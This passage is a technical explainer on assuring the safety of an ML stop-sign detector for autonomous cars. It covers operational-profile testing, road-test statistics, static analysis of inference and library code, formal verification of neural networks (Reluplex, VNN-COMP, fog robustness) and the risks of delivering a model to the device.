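A larger problem is that the estimate is about a quarter of the measured test error, although both should measure the same thing if the test points follow the operational profile. Cells with no labelled data may be one cause. Their "correct" label comes from a vote among the network's own answers, so a cell where the network is always wrong counts as one where it is always right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions. For the stop-sign detector, signs with snow over their edges might form such a region. The team should therefore use the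 model to find where failures matter most, not to replace a measured error rate with a lower one.

Camera images have too many dimensions for anyone to test every cell, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the profile from those, and examine a random sample of small regions around known images. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects and on a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign. On the robot, they also tried adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network's answers more stable. Mean average precision fell from 0.98 with ordinary training to about 0.81 with adversarial training, and they warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in stability.

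Rare cases are a problem for any method that samples inputs as they occur in use. If one stop sign in 1,000 is hand-held, a random sample of 299 signs has a 74% chance of containing none. A detector that missed every hand-held sign would add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall miss rate, yet each miss could put a road worker in danger. The team should test these signs as a separate group, in which 59 successes again support a 95% claim, and weight the groups by how often they occur only when calculating the overall rate. To find such groups, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest studying past incidents and looking for difficult cases in the distribution of test cases, though both methods may miss a case that nobody has thought of.

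The profile can also change after the trials. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which gives its makers 90% confidence in a claim about its safety there. The car then moves to another city. If the makers are 99% confident that it will be at least as safe there, they need about 19 million more miles without a death to make the same claim. If they are only 80% confident, they need about 170 million, far more than in the first city. They can transfer the original confidence only as far as they can show that the two cities are alike.

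A car can measure some changes in its surroundings while it is running. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes that a self-parking car use current light, rain and fog to recalculate the confidence in its object detector. This would not help with a change that the car doesn't measure, such as a new design of stop sign.

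### What driving data can add

Data from public roads are not subject to the doubts about simulation, but they may not measure safety. The 2021 Adelard report includes an example based on 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles. A disengagement is a switch from automated driving to the human backup driver, and California required companies to report each one. Bloomfield and colleagues use these figures to claim, with 95% confidence, that the car would have at most 89 crashes per million miles.

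The claim appears to count every disengagement as a crash, which is cautious but makes the limit too weak to be useful. Bloomfield and colleagues put the rate for ordinary cars at about 2 crashes per million miles in one place and 4.7 in another, so the limit is between 19 and 45 times the human rate. Counting only the disengagements that prevented a crash would give a tighter limit. Simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that about one in five disengagements started by the driver prevented a collision, but it was less clear how to treat those started by the car.

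The lowest disengagement rate of any company in California fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. Safer cars could explain this, but so could easier roads, more trusting drivers or a higher threshold for handing over control. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted statistical models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasts from such models are useful for planning but not for safety decisions. A company could cut its disengagement rate by telling drivers to intervene less often, which would make the trials more dangerous.

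These figures come from cars with backup drivers, so they cannot be used to judge the driverless fleets of 2026. When there is no driver to take over, crashes and injuries are more direct measures. The rarer the event, the more miles a fleet must drive to support a claim about it. If human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles, 1.5 million miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse. For deaths, it would take 275 million miles without one. Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, about a fourteenth of that distance. A low rate of minor crashes makes a low death rate more plausible, but the two can have different causes, and a car that is excellent at avoiding slow bumps in traffic might still miss a stop sign at speed.

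Crash data also describe the whole car. A fleet that never has an accident at a stop sign may have an excellent detector, or a mediocre one helped by a good map and careful drivers in other cars. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that road reports probably understate the failures of individual sensors, because other parts of the car compensate for them. To get evidence about the detector, the fleet could compare its detections with a map of stop signs and log every sign the detector missed, even if no accident followed. Each new sign would then count as one trial, but the log would not record a miss if the sign was temporary and not on the map.

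## What can static analysis of the software show?

When a fleet's log shows a missed sign, the cause may be the trained network or a fault in the ordinary code around it, and it is hard to tell which from road data. Static analysis is used to look for faults in the code itself.

The stop-sign detector depends on four kinds of software. Inference code in the car passes each camera frame through the network and turns the resulting numbers into boxes. Training code adjusts the weights. Data-processing scripts resize images, convert labels and calculate test scores. Third-party libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used toolkits for building neural networks, do most of the arithmetic.

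A fault in the training code can affect the car only through the weights, and verification tests measure what those weights do. A fault in the inference code may depend on the contents of the computer's memory, so it can stay hidden in every test and then appear on the road. A fault in a scoring script leaves the detector unchanged but makes the test evidence wrong. The inference code, the scoring scripts and the library functions they call therefore deserve the closest analysis.

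### How a tool finds a fault without running the program

The simplest tools search the text of a program for functions that programmers often misuse. More capable tools work out the order in which statements can run and where each value comes from. Some then use abstract interpretation, which *On the Design of Generic Static Analyzers for Modern Imperative Languages* describes as mimicking a program's execution "on an abstract domain". For numbers, this often means following a range that contains every value a variable could have. The stop-sign software offers examples of five common faults:

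- Out-of-bounds access: the code keeps its 100 best boxes at positions 0 to 99, but a counter can range from 0 to 100. At 100, the program reads or writes whatever comes next in memory.
- Overflow: an 8-bit colour value ranges from 0 to 255. Adding 10 gives a range of 10 to 265, which no longer fits in 8 bits.
- Division by zero: a script divides by the number of signs in a group of images, and that number can be zero.
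- Unchecked memory release: a C program must return memory it no longer needs. The tool tracks each block and warns if the program could release it twice or use it after releasing it.
- Data race: two parts of a program can use the same memory at the same time, at least one of them can change it, and nothing makes either wait.

The tool's ranges are often too wide. For example, if an earlier check guarantees that every group of images contains a sign, but the tool cannot analyze that check, it will warn about a division by zero that can't happen. To prove that a program has no fault of a given kind, a tool has to cover every possible execution, which usually produces more false alarms. Many popular tools ignore some executions to reduce warnings, so a program that passes may still contain the fault.

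### From a stray memory read to a missed sign

In the last layer of a detector, the score for a box may come from a sum,

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*,

which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns into a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose that *z* is 0.3 for a real stop sign. The confidence is then 0.57, and the car accepts the box because its threshold is 0.5. Now suppose that a programmer let the loop run one step too far, so that it also multiplies the two numbers that happen to follow the weights and the inputs in memory. If their product is −0.5, *z* drops to −0.2, the confidence drops to 0.45, and the car ignores the sign. The program doesn't crash as long as those numbers are in memory it may read. On the developers' workstation the same locations might contain zeros, and every test would give the right answer.

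A static analyser could find this loop, but the team would still have to work out how much it matters. In the TIGARS report, Bloomfield and colleagues explain that an engineer can usually see what an array is for in conventional software, whereas the effect of one wrong number in a network depends on how sensitive the output is to it. They also cite a robot in which a "not a number" value, the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0, could cause uncontrolled acceleration. In a detector, such a value could hide a sign, because the test "confidence is above 0.5" is false when the confidence is not a number.

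### Polyspace and the YOLO detector

Bloomfield and colleagues tried static analysis on YOLO because its source code is public and an early prototype of the golf cart's speed control had used it. They ran Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial tool common in safety-critical industries, on the C and C++ code. It checks for likely bugs and breaches of MISRA C, a set of rules for writing C in critical systems. They analysed the program that classifies an image, the libraries for training, image handling and matrix arithmetic, and third-party code for graphics processors and a webcam.

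The tool found many places where the program called free(), the C function that releases memory, without checking whether the release was valid. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this could load incorrect but plausible weights into the network, and the car would then be running an untested network. The tool also found files that the program opened but never closed, and weaknesses that could let an attacker overwrite memory.

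Static analysis found possible divisions by zero in the training code, including in the loss calculation. According to the study, these would likely cause crashes if the system trains while in use. But in floating-point arithmetic, which training normally uses, division by zero usually gives infinity or "not a number" and the program continues. The bad value could then spread through the weights, which would be harder to notice than a crash.

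The code also broke two mandatory MISRA rules about C's standard functions for handling text and blocks of memory. Breaches of rule 21.17 could make the program behave unpredictably if a configuration file was corrupt. Bloomfield and colleagues link breaches of rule 21.18 to memory leaks, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. But that rule requires the program to give these functions a valid size, and a wrong size more directly risks reading or writing past the end of a block. They suggest monitoring whether YOLO is still running and entering a safe state if it stops. This would detect a crash, but YOLO could still produce wrong answers while running.

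The finding that could most clearly lead to a missed sign was a possible data race in a demonstration program. One part of the code could change a stored webcam image while another part was using it, so the detector might miss an object or report one that wasn't there. The harm may depend on whether the failure recurs before the decision component acts. The stop-sign car waits for several detections, so it could tolerate an occasional corrupted frame, but if the race occurs mainly when the computer is busy, it might corrupt many frames in a row.

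Bloomfield and colleagues did not publish a count of the findings or establish which were real faults. They planned to walk through the code to see which training and classification functions the bugs affected, and they postponed checking whether mathematical bugs in the training routines had changed the network. The study shows that an ordinary commercial tool works on this kind of code and gives engineers specific lines to check, but it contains no evidence that any of the faults changed a detection.

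### From a tool report to a claim

For the platform branch that the Adelard templates leave undeveloped, Bloomfield and colleagues only refer to the TIGARS work for examples of static analysis. For the stop-sign detector's inference code, part of that branch might run as follows, from the top claim down to the evidence:

1. No memory fault, overflow, division by zero or data race in the car's inference code changes the detector's output.
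2. Revision 213 of the inference code contains no such fault, and revision 213 is what runs in the car.
3. The tool reports faults of these kinds when they are present, and the team has dealt correctly with every warning.
4. A named version of the tool, with listed settings, examined every file in revision 213 and gave 34 warnings.

Suppose the tool gave 40 warnings for revision 212. The team judged six to be real faults and 30 to be false alarms, but could not decide about the other four. Fixing the six faults produced revision 213, so the team had to run the tool again. Claim 4 states only what the new tool report records, but the step up to claim 3 is harder to justify.

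Engineers have to judge which warnings to dismiss, and they tire of doing so. If each dismissal has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 "false alarms" is real is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A second engineer should review the dismissals, and the team should record a reason for each. Rewriting the code to remove the warning is better where possible.

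The four undecided warnings are defeaters. The team could resolve them by replacing the code or adding a guard that reacts if a value goes out of range. If neither is practicable, the duty holders have to decide whether to accept the risk.

The tool may also be at fault. The Adelard pattern for evidence splits the claim into one that the report appears to demonstrate the point and another that the report is trustworthy. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest supporting trustworthiness with good process, competent people, controlled versions and adequate security. They warn that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive", since it must also be trustworthy, and suggest arguing trustworthiness once if the same reasons apply across the whole case.

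In practice, the argument can stop at a direct test of the tool. The team could plant known faults in a copy of the inference code and count how many the tool reports. If it finds 59 out of 59, the calculation used for stop signs gives 95% confidence that the tool finds at least 95% of such faults. This holds only if the planted faults resemble the ones programmers make. A tool may be excellent at finding loops that run one step too far but poor at finding data races, so each kind of fault needs its own test.

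### Why Python is harder to analyse

Most training code and data scripts are in Python. In 2020 Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that no static analysis existed for Python beyond linters, which check for simple slips and poor style. Much of the difficulty comes from dynamic typing. In C, a programmer declares that "boxes" is an array of numbers and it stays one, whereas in Python the same name can refer to a list of boxes on one line and text on the next. If a tool can't determine an object's type, it may be unable to tell which function a call will run, which makes it hard to work out the order of statements and the flow of data. Programmers can add type hints, but Python does not enforce them when the program runs.

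The statement about linters was too strong even then. In *Ariadne*, Dolby, Shinnar and colleagues (2018) had already extended an analysis framework to Python programs that use TensorFlow. They were worried about code whose results "look plausible but are meaningless". Their tool tracks the shapes of tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks operate on. In their main example, a program receives each image as a row of 784 numbers and rearranges it into a square of 28 by 28. If the programmer declares the input format, the tool can check that the sizes match and that height and width end up in the right places. To do this, it must determine which function each call runs and which names refer to the same object, and each answer depends on the other. It also needs a description of how TensorFlow behaves, which Dolby and colleagues wrote by hand.

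Python libraries pass their heavy arithmetic to C or C++, so faults can also arise where the languages meet. *Challenges of Multilingual Program Specification and Analysis* (2024) describes an analysis that tracks values through both Python and C and defines what each operation at the boundary between them means. Later research includes *CPyGraph* (2026), a framework for analysing the bytecode that Python translates programs into, and *A View from the Bridge* (2026), on type errors at the boundary with native code. A team using such tools would need to establish how well they work on its own scripts. For software that runs in the car, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering a rewrite in a language that existing tools can verify.

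The TIGARS report also states that Python itself prevents overflow. This is true of Python's built-in whole numbers, which take up more memory as they grow. But ML programs do most of their arithmetic with libraries that store each number in a fixed number of bits. *Data types*, a page in the manual for NumPy, Python's main numerical library, shows that 32-bit arithmetic gives −1,486,618,624 for 100⁹ instead of 10¹⁸. In an example from *pyscg-0002*, part of the Open Source Security Foundation's guide to secure Python, adding 1 to the largest 64-bit number makes it negative, and the program prints a warning and continues.

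Images are especially vulnerable to overflow because they usually store each colour value in only 8 bits. OpenCV's *Arithmetic Operations on Images* shows that adding 10 to 250 gives 4 in NumPy, while OpenCV's own function stops at 255. If a script used NumPy to brighten training images this way, the brightest parts of a stop sign's white lettering would turn almost black, and the network would learn from unrealistic signs. To catch this, an analyser would have to determine that the values are 8-bit, which is often impossible from the text of a Python script alone.

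### How many faults do the tools find?

Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, tested five free tools on 410 known bugs in the C and C++ code of PyTorch, TensorFlow and two other libraries. They ran the tools on the code as it stood before each fix. Two of the researchers then checked whether warnings on lines changed by the fix described the same bug, and whether warnings elsewhere were connected to it. The tools found 6 of the 410 bugs, or about 1.5%, though a later passage in the paper counts only four different bugs. The abstract gives the rate as 0.01%, apparently a mistake for the fraction 0.01.

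Only Flawfinder and RATS, which just search the text for risky functions, found any of the bugs. Cppcheck, Infer and the Clang Static Analyzer build a fuller model of the program but found none. Many of the bugs involved the libraries' own conventions. In one TensorFlow example, a programmer wrote a comment assuming that an array has at least three dimensions, but the code never checks this. To catch the bug, a tool would have to follow the array from the user's call down to that line and know which TensorFlow functions count as checks.

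Shiri Harzevili and colleagues cite an earlier study in which static analysis tools found between 20% and 53% of the bugs in other real programs. Their own test may understate the tools' value, because developers who already use an analyser tend to fix the bugs it reports before release, leaving the ones it misses. The test also did not include Polyspace.

Even so, a clean report from a tool this weak is almost no evidence that the code is free of faults. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its code contains a certain fault. A clean report lowers that chance only to 49.6% if the tool would find the fault 1.5% of the time, but to about 5% if it would find it 95% of the time.

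Language models have since made analysing these libraries much more productive. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents PHOENIX, which looks for places where one layer of PyTorch breaks an assumption made in another. PHOENIX starts from 40 past bug fixes and 16 general types of software weakness. For each of these, a language model summarises what goes wrong and names a function where something similar might occur, and the system retrieves the code. The model then describes how properties such as an array's shape should pass from Python to the C++ or GPU code, and checks whether the code preserves them.

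| Tool | Warnings about PyTorch | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX | 36 | 31 |
| Bandit (Python) | 172 | 1 |
| Clang Static Analyzer (C, C++ and graphics-processor code) | 218 | 0 |

PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of the 31 bugs and accepted fixes for 20. In a version that did not retrieve the actual code, the model hallucinated some of the context, and 26 of its 43 warnings were false.

One of the library bugs was in a layer for three-dimensional data. The code should find item *n* in a batch by skipping *n* × depth × height × width × channels numbers, but a programmer had left out the depth. With a depth of 8, the program would look for the second item an eighth of the way through the first. It might not crash, so the network could learn from the wrong numbers without anyone noticing. A detector that examines single camera frames would probably not use this layer, but one that examines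 short video clips might.

Yang and colleagues measured how many of PHOENIX's warnings were correct, but not what share of PyTorch's bugs it finds. Two systems that test PyTorch by running generated programs found 20 bugs between them, and PHOENIX had found only one of those, so a clean PHOENIX report is weak evidence that a library function is sound. A language model can also give different answers on different runs, and PHOENIX processes each of its 56 starting items ten times to reduce this effect. A safety case that relied on PHOENIX would need a record of the model, the prompts and every run.

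Some faults can't be found from the code alone because they depend on the data. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (Meijer, Sandahl and Varró, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that works badly when its inputs have very different scales. The script is correct only if the data file contains scaled numbers. The paper's tool traces the data back to the file, loads all or part of it, and checks its properties against "contracts", which are written rules about what each library function needs. If the script transforms the data first, further rules describe what the transformation guarantees, so the tool can still check the script before anyone trains the model.

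Meijer and colleagues tried the tool on 21 randomly chosen scripts from Kaggle, a data-science website, and reported faults in five. Of the 17 breaches reported, seven depended on the data, all in one script. Five of those seven were correct, and the other two were false alarms about a step that fills in missing values. The tool flagged the step as unnecessary because the part of the file it loaded had no missing values, although the complete file did. The prototype does not cover deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch, so it could not yet check the stop-sign detector. A contract for that detector might require training images and camera frames to have the same range of colour values.

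### Which claims can the evidence support?

| Claim about the stop-sign detector | What static analysis can contribute |
|---|---|
| The inference code never divides by zero | Strong support, if the tool covers every execution and the team has resolved every warning |
| The inference code follows the mandatory MISRA rules | Strong support for rules that a tool can check fully; other rules also need human review |
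| PyTorch has no fault that affects the detector | Little support from a clean report; a list of faults to fix or avoid |
| The scoring script calculates recall correctly | Partial support; the analysis can rule out an overflow but may accept a wrong formula |
| The detector finds 95% of stop signs | No direct support |

A scoring script that divides by the number of reported signs instead of the number of real ones calculates precision and labels it recall. None of the five kinds of check would detect this mistake, because the code is valid. The team can catch it by running the script on a few images and comparing the result with a score worked out by hand. Stronger proof is possible in principle. Bloomfield and colleagues cite researchers who built an ML system with a proof assistant, which is software that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the implementation was free of errors.

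Even a strong result applies only to the code the tool examined. If converting the model for the car's computer generates new code, that code needs its own analysis. The trained weights need different methods. YOLO reads them from a file when it starts, so Polyspace would give the same warnings for a well-trained network as for one with random weights.

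## Can a trained network be checked without running test cases?

Once training ends, a network is a fixed formula. A verification tool can analyze that formula over a whole region of inputs at once, much as source-code analysis tracks ranges of values through a program. It can prove that some properties hold for every input in the region.

Researchers have worked most on pointwise robustness. A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x*, within a distance η, if

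*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with max |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ η.

For an image, *x* is the list of pixel values, and η is the most that any one value may change. Testing cannot cover every image within that limit. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values, and if each can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are about 10¹²⁸⁸ images to try. The definition doesn't require the answer to be right, so a detector that misses a sign in an image, and still misses it after every allowed change, is robust at that image.

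### Bounds and exact solutions

Many networks rely on a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a toy network has two inputs and reports a stop sign whenever this score is positive:

*s* = 2·ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1).

At *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5, the score is 0.5. To prove robustness there with η = 0.1, a tool must show that *s* stays positive for every *x*₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and every *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.

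Bound propagation passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The first term of the score is therefore between 0.6 and 1.4, the second is between 0.3 and 0.7, and *s* is between 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. The result is inconclusive because this range includes negative scores. However, a score of −0.1 is impossible, because *x*₁ would have to be 0.9 in the first term and 1.1 in the second.

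An exact solver keeps track of such connections. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout the region, so they change nothing, and the score simplifies to

*s* = 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) = *x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1.

Its minimum, at *x*₁ = 0.9 and *x*₂ = 0.6, is 0.1. The score is always positive, which proves robustness.

The solver's work grows when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. With η = 0.3, the inputs to both ReLUs range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the solver may have to consider four cases. In one of them it finds a counterexample at *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.8, where the score is −0.5. A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

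Branch and bound combines the two methods by splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose. In the toy network with η = 0.1, a tool could divide the range of *x*₁ at 0.95 and 1.0. Simple bounds then give minimum scores of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three parts, which is enough for a proof.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave an influential early demonstration of exact solving in *Reluplex*. They studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, which advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had already built the system as a lookup table of more than two gigabytes and wanted to replace the table with 45 small networks that fit in three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of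 conflict" to a strong turn.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. It lets a trial solution temporarily break some of the ReLU rules, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repeated repairs. Katz and colleagues also prove that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

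Reluplex was tested on ten properties. One is that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved this in about five and a half hours. Another is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, in about 110 hours altogether, and ran out of time on the other four.

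One failed check produced a counterexample confirming a disagreement between a network and the lookup table that engineers had already seen in simulation, and they planned to retrain that network. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property was at fault.

ACAS Xu is well suited to proof because its inputs are a few physical quantities and engineers can specify what the advice should be. No one can write such a specification for camera images, so a tool can check only substitute properties, such as whether the answer stays the same for images that differ slightly from a given photograph. Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover only the advice, and engineers need a further argument to show that aircraft following it will avoid each other.

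### What the tools could handle in 2026

Developers of verification tools compete every year on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams with 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

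The table gives the winner's results on some of the problems. "Refuted" means that the tool found a counterexample.

| Problem | Networks | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 45 networks of about 13,000 parameters | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 3 convolutional networks, up to 262,000 parameters | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photograph classification (VGG-16) | 1 convolutional network, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
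| Small-image classification | 2 vision transformers of about 70,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object detection | 1 reduced version of YOLO | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 3 binarised networks, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tools have become much faster since Reluplex. Each ACAS Xu case had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186.

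The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The tool handled every case for the largest network but left more than a third of the cases for the tiny transformers unsettled. Transformers involve more complicated functions than ReLU, and the organisers of the transformer problem had also removed the easy cases. In the VGG-16 problem, some cases allow changes to only a single pixel.

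The traffic-sign networks are binarised, meaning most of their weights are either +1 or −1. The best of them classifies 96% of German test images correctly, but no tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases (nine images with five values of η each). The 36 counterexamples mean that the networks really are fragile, since anyone can run such an image through the network and see the answer change.

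The YOLO problem is closest to the stop-sign detector. It requires at least one box to still identify the same object, with enough confidence, after any small change to the image. This rule doesn't limit false detections. The images are also only 52 pixels wide. If an image that size covered the car camera's 60-degree view, a stop sign 80 metres away would be less than half a pixel wide.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained in this way that correctly classifies 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With η at 2/255 of the brightness range, α,β-CROWN could prove both correctness and robustness for only 66.0% of the images. A network of the same design trained for η at 8/255 classifies 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove both properties for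 35.5%. These figures can't be used to predict the accuracy of a stop-sign detector, which does a different task, but a team that trained its detector this way would have to check that its accuracy stayed at or above 95%.

### Three claims behind a proof

In AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues treat formal verification as an optional addition to testing. For formal verification, their template requires that the property holds for the model, that it captures the intent of the safety requirement, and that the formal model represents both the trained network and its surroundings well enough.

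The first claim depends on the tool. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Many of these were invalid counterexamples, which are easy to detect, but false proofs are harder to notice. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, while no other tool reported more than 123. The competition accepts a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the organisers of this problem had removed the cases where they could find one. ACT's additional proofs may be correct, but the competition had no way to check them. A team can reduce this doubt by running two independent tools and testing each on problems with known answers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

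The second claim is the hardest to support for a camera. AMLAS records it as a justification, a GSN element with no evidence beneath it, so a team could simply assert the claim in one sentence.

The third claim can fail because verification tools usually reason about ideal arithmetic, while a computer rounds its results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences in the order or precision of calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verification tool in the study. Because they were designed to mislead the tools, the experiment shows what an attacker could do but not how often ordinary rounding invalidates a proof. Accidental rounding is less likely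 to invalidate a proof if the proved score stays well above zero, like the 0.1 in the toy network, than if the margin is only a millionth.

### The fog example

Paterson and colleagues apply these ideas to fog, which is especially difficult for the stop-sign car's camera. They want to show that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. They propose using DeepCert, a tool from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, which blends each pixel with the colour of the fog:

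*x*′ = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*.

Here *C* is the fog colour and ε is the amount of fog. At ε = 0 the image is clear, and at ε = 1 it is one solid colour. The tool adds this formula to the equations for the network and looks for any amount of fog, up to a chosen limit, that changes the answer.

The AMLAS example includes a graph of mean average precision that falls below the required level when ε exceeds 0.5. If the car will never encounter fog that thick in normal use, the team can argue that the requirement is met. The 0.5 is illustrative, and Paterson and colleagues did not measure it on a detector.

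A real threshold would also need translating into metres. Meteorologists often define visibility *V* as the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. For a sign at distance *d*, this gives

ε = 1 − 0.05^(*d*/*V*),

provided that pixel values are proportional to light. At 80 metres, ε is 0.5 when visibility is about 350 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, ε is 0.91, although a driver could still just make out the sign. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore fall short of the goal of matching a competent driver at that distance.

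The formula also applies the same amount of fog across the whole image. This is reasonable for a close-up of one sign, but in a full camera frame, distant objects should look foggier than near ones. The 2021 study acknowledges that realistic fog needs a more complex model.

Its small experiments with formal proof used 30 images of one type of sign and two simple networks that classify close-ups of German speed-limit signs, with accuracies of 82% and 85%. For all 30 images, the proof gave the same fog threshold as a series of ordinary tests. This is not surprising, because fog changes each image along a single line from clear to solid colour, and closely spaced tests can cover a line well. Proof has a bigger advantage when thousands of pixels can change independently.

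### What is a robustness proof worth?

In the TIGARS report, Bloomfield and colleagues reject pointwise robustness as evidence that an autonomous system is safe, writing that "we fail to see the claim" it could support. Their main reason is that nobody can list all the images a car will meet, so nobody can prove robustness around each of them. They also point out that distance in pixel values doesn't match human vision. Two images can be equally far from the original, yet one may look identical to it and the other obviously different. And an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign doesn't need to make invisible changes to pixels, because covering the sign is easier.

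This objection is correct for the claim that the detector finds 95% of stop signs. A proof about a thousand photographs does not cover signs outside that set, and a sticker changes a few pixels by far more than η. But pointwise robustness can support a narrower claim, such as that camera noise of up to two brightness levels does not change the detector's output on any image in the verification set. A failed proof is weaker evidence about the effect of noise, because the tool looks for the worst possible combination of pixel changes, which random noise might never produce.

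The fog method addresses the complaint about pixel distance, since ε describes something that happens on roads. The 2021 study also gives some evidence that the choice of measure matters. On one image, the first network tolerated pixel changes of only 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the second tolerated 0.006. But the first tolerated more fog, with a threshold of 0.62 against 0.53, so a team choosing by pixel robustness would have picked the worse network for that sign in fog.

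Fog proofs cover only the signs in the verification set, so the team must combine them with sampling. If it picks 59 signs at random and proves that the detector recognises each one in a clear image and at every fog level up to 0.5, it can claim with 95% confidence that the same is true of at least 95% of such signs. The proofs replace tests at many fog levels, but the team needs as many signs as before.

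Other physical changes are harder to cover. One problem in the 2026 competition concerns movements of an indoor robot's camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the problem's 100 cases. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a car travelling at 17 metres per second moves about 57 centimetres between frames.

Another approach is to generate a vision system's images from a small set of physical inputs. In a problem based on a taxiing aircraft, a generator network draws the taxiway from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The tool then examines the generator and the steering network together, and the winning tool settled all 60 cases. A stop-sign team could build a similar generator with inputs for distance, angle and light. The proof would cover only signs the generator draws, so the team would need to show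 that they resemble real ones, as it must for synthetic rain.

Proof is most valuable for components that engineers can specify. Bloomfield and colleagues call Reluplex promising for such systems and expect it to suit some planning software in autonomous vehicles. The aircraft-parts problem is similar, because its rules include expected ranges for a part's remaining life, given ranges of sensor readings. If the stop-sign car's decision component were a small trained network, a team could try to prove that it always brakes when the detector has confirmed a sign and the car has just enough room to stop. A proof would be direct evidence for a safety requirement, but it would assume the detections are correct, so the car could still drive past a sign that the detector missed.

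## What must be shown when the model is delivered to the device?

Delivery is everything between when a model is approved in the laboratory and when it runs in the product. In CAE terms it is a substitution, so the team needs a side claim that the laboratory model and the one in the car behave alike.

### From the training file to the car

Each of six steps can make that side claim false:

- Export: software writes the trained network to a file that lists its operations and weights. It may leave out a detail that the training software supplied automatically.
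- Conversion: a tool rewrites the file for the software on the device. If the device lacks an operation, the tool may substitute one that isn't quite equivalent.
- Compression: a tool stores the weights with fewer digits, which changes every calculation slightly.
- Compilation: a compiler turns the model into instructions for the device's processor. It may reorder or merge calculations, which changes the rounding.
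- Installation: someone copies the result to the device, and may copy last month's version.
- Integration: engineers connect the model to the camera and the decision component. Some software stores colours in the order red, green, blue, and some in the order blue, green, red. If the camera and the network use different orders, a red stop sign looks blue to the network.

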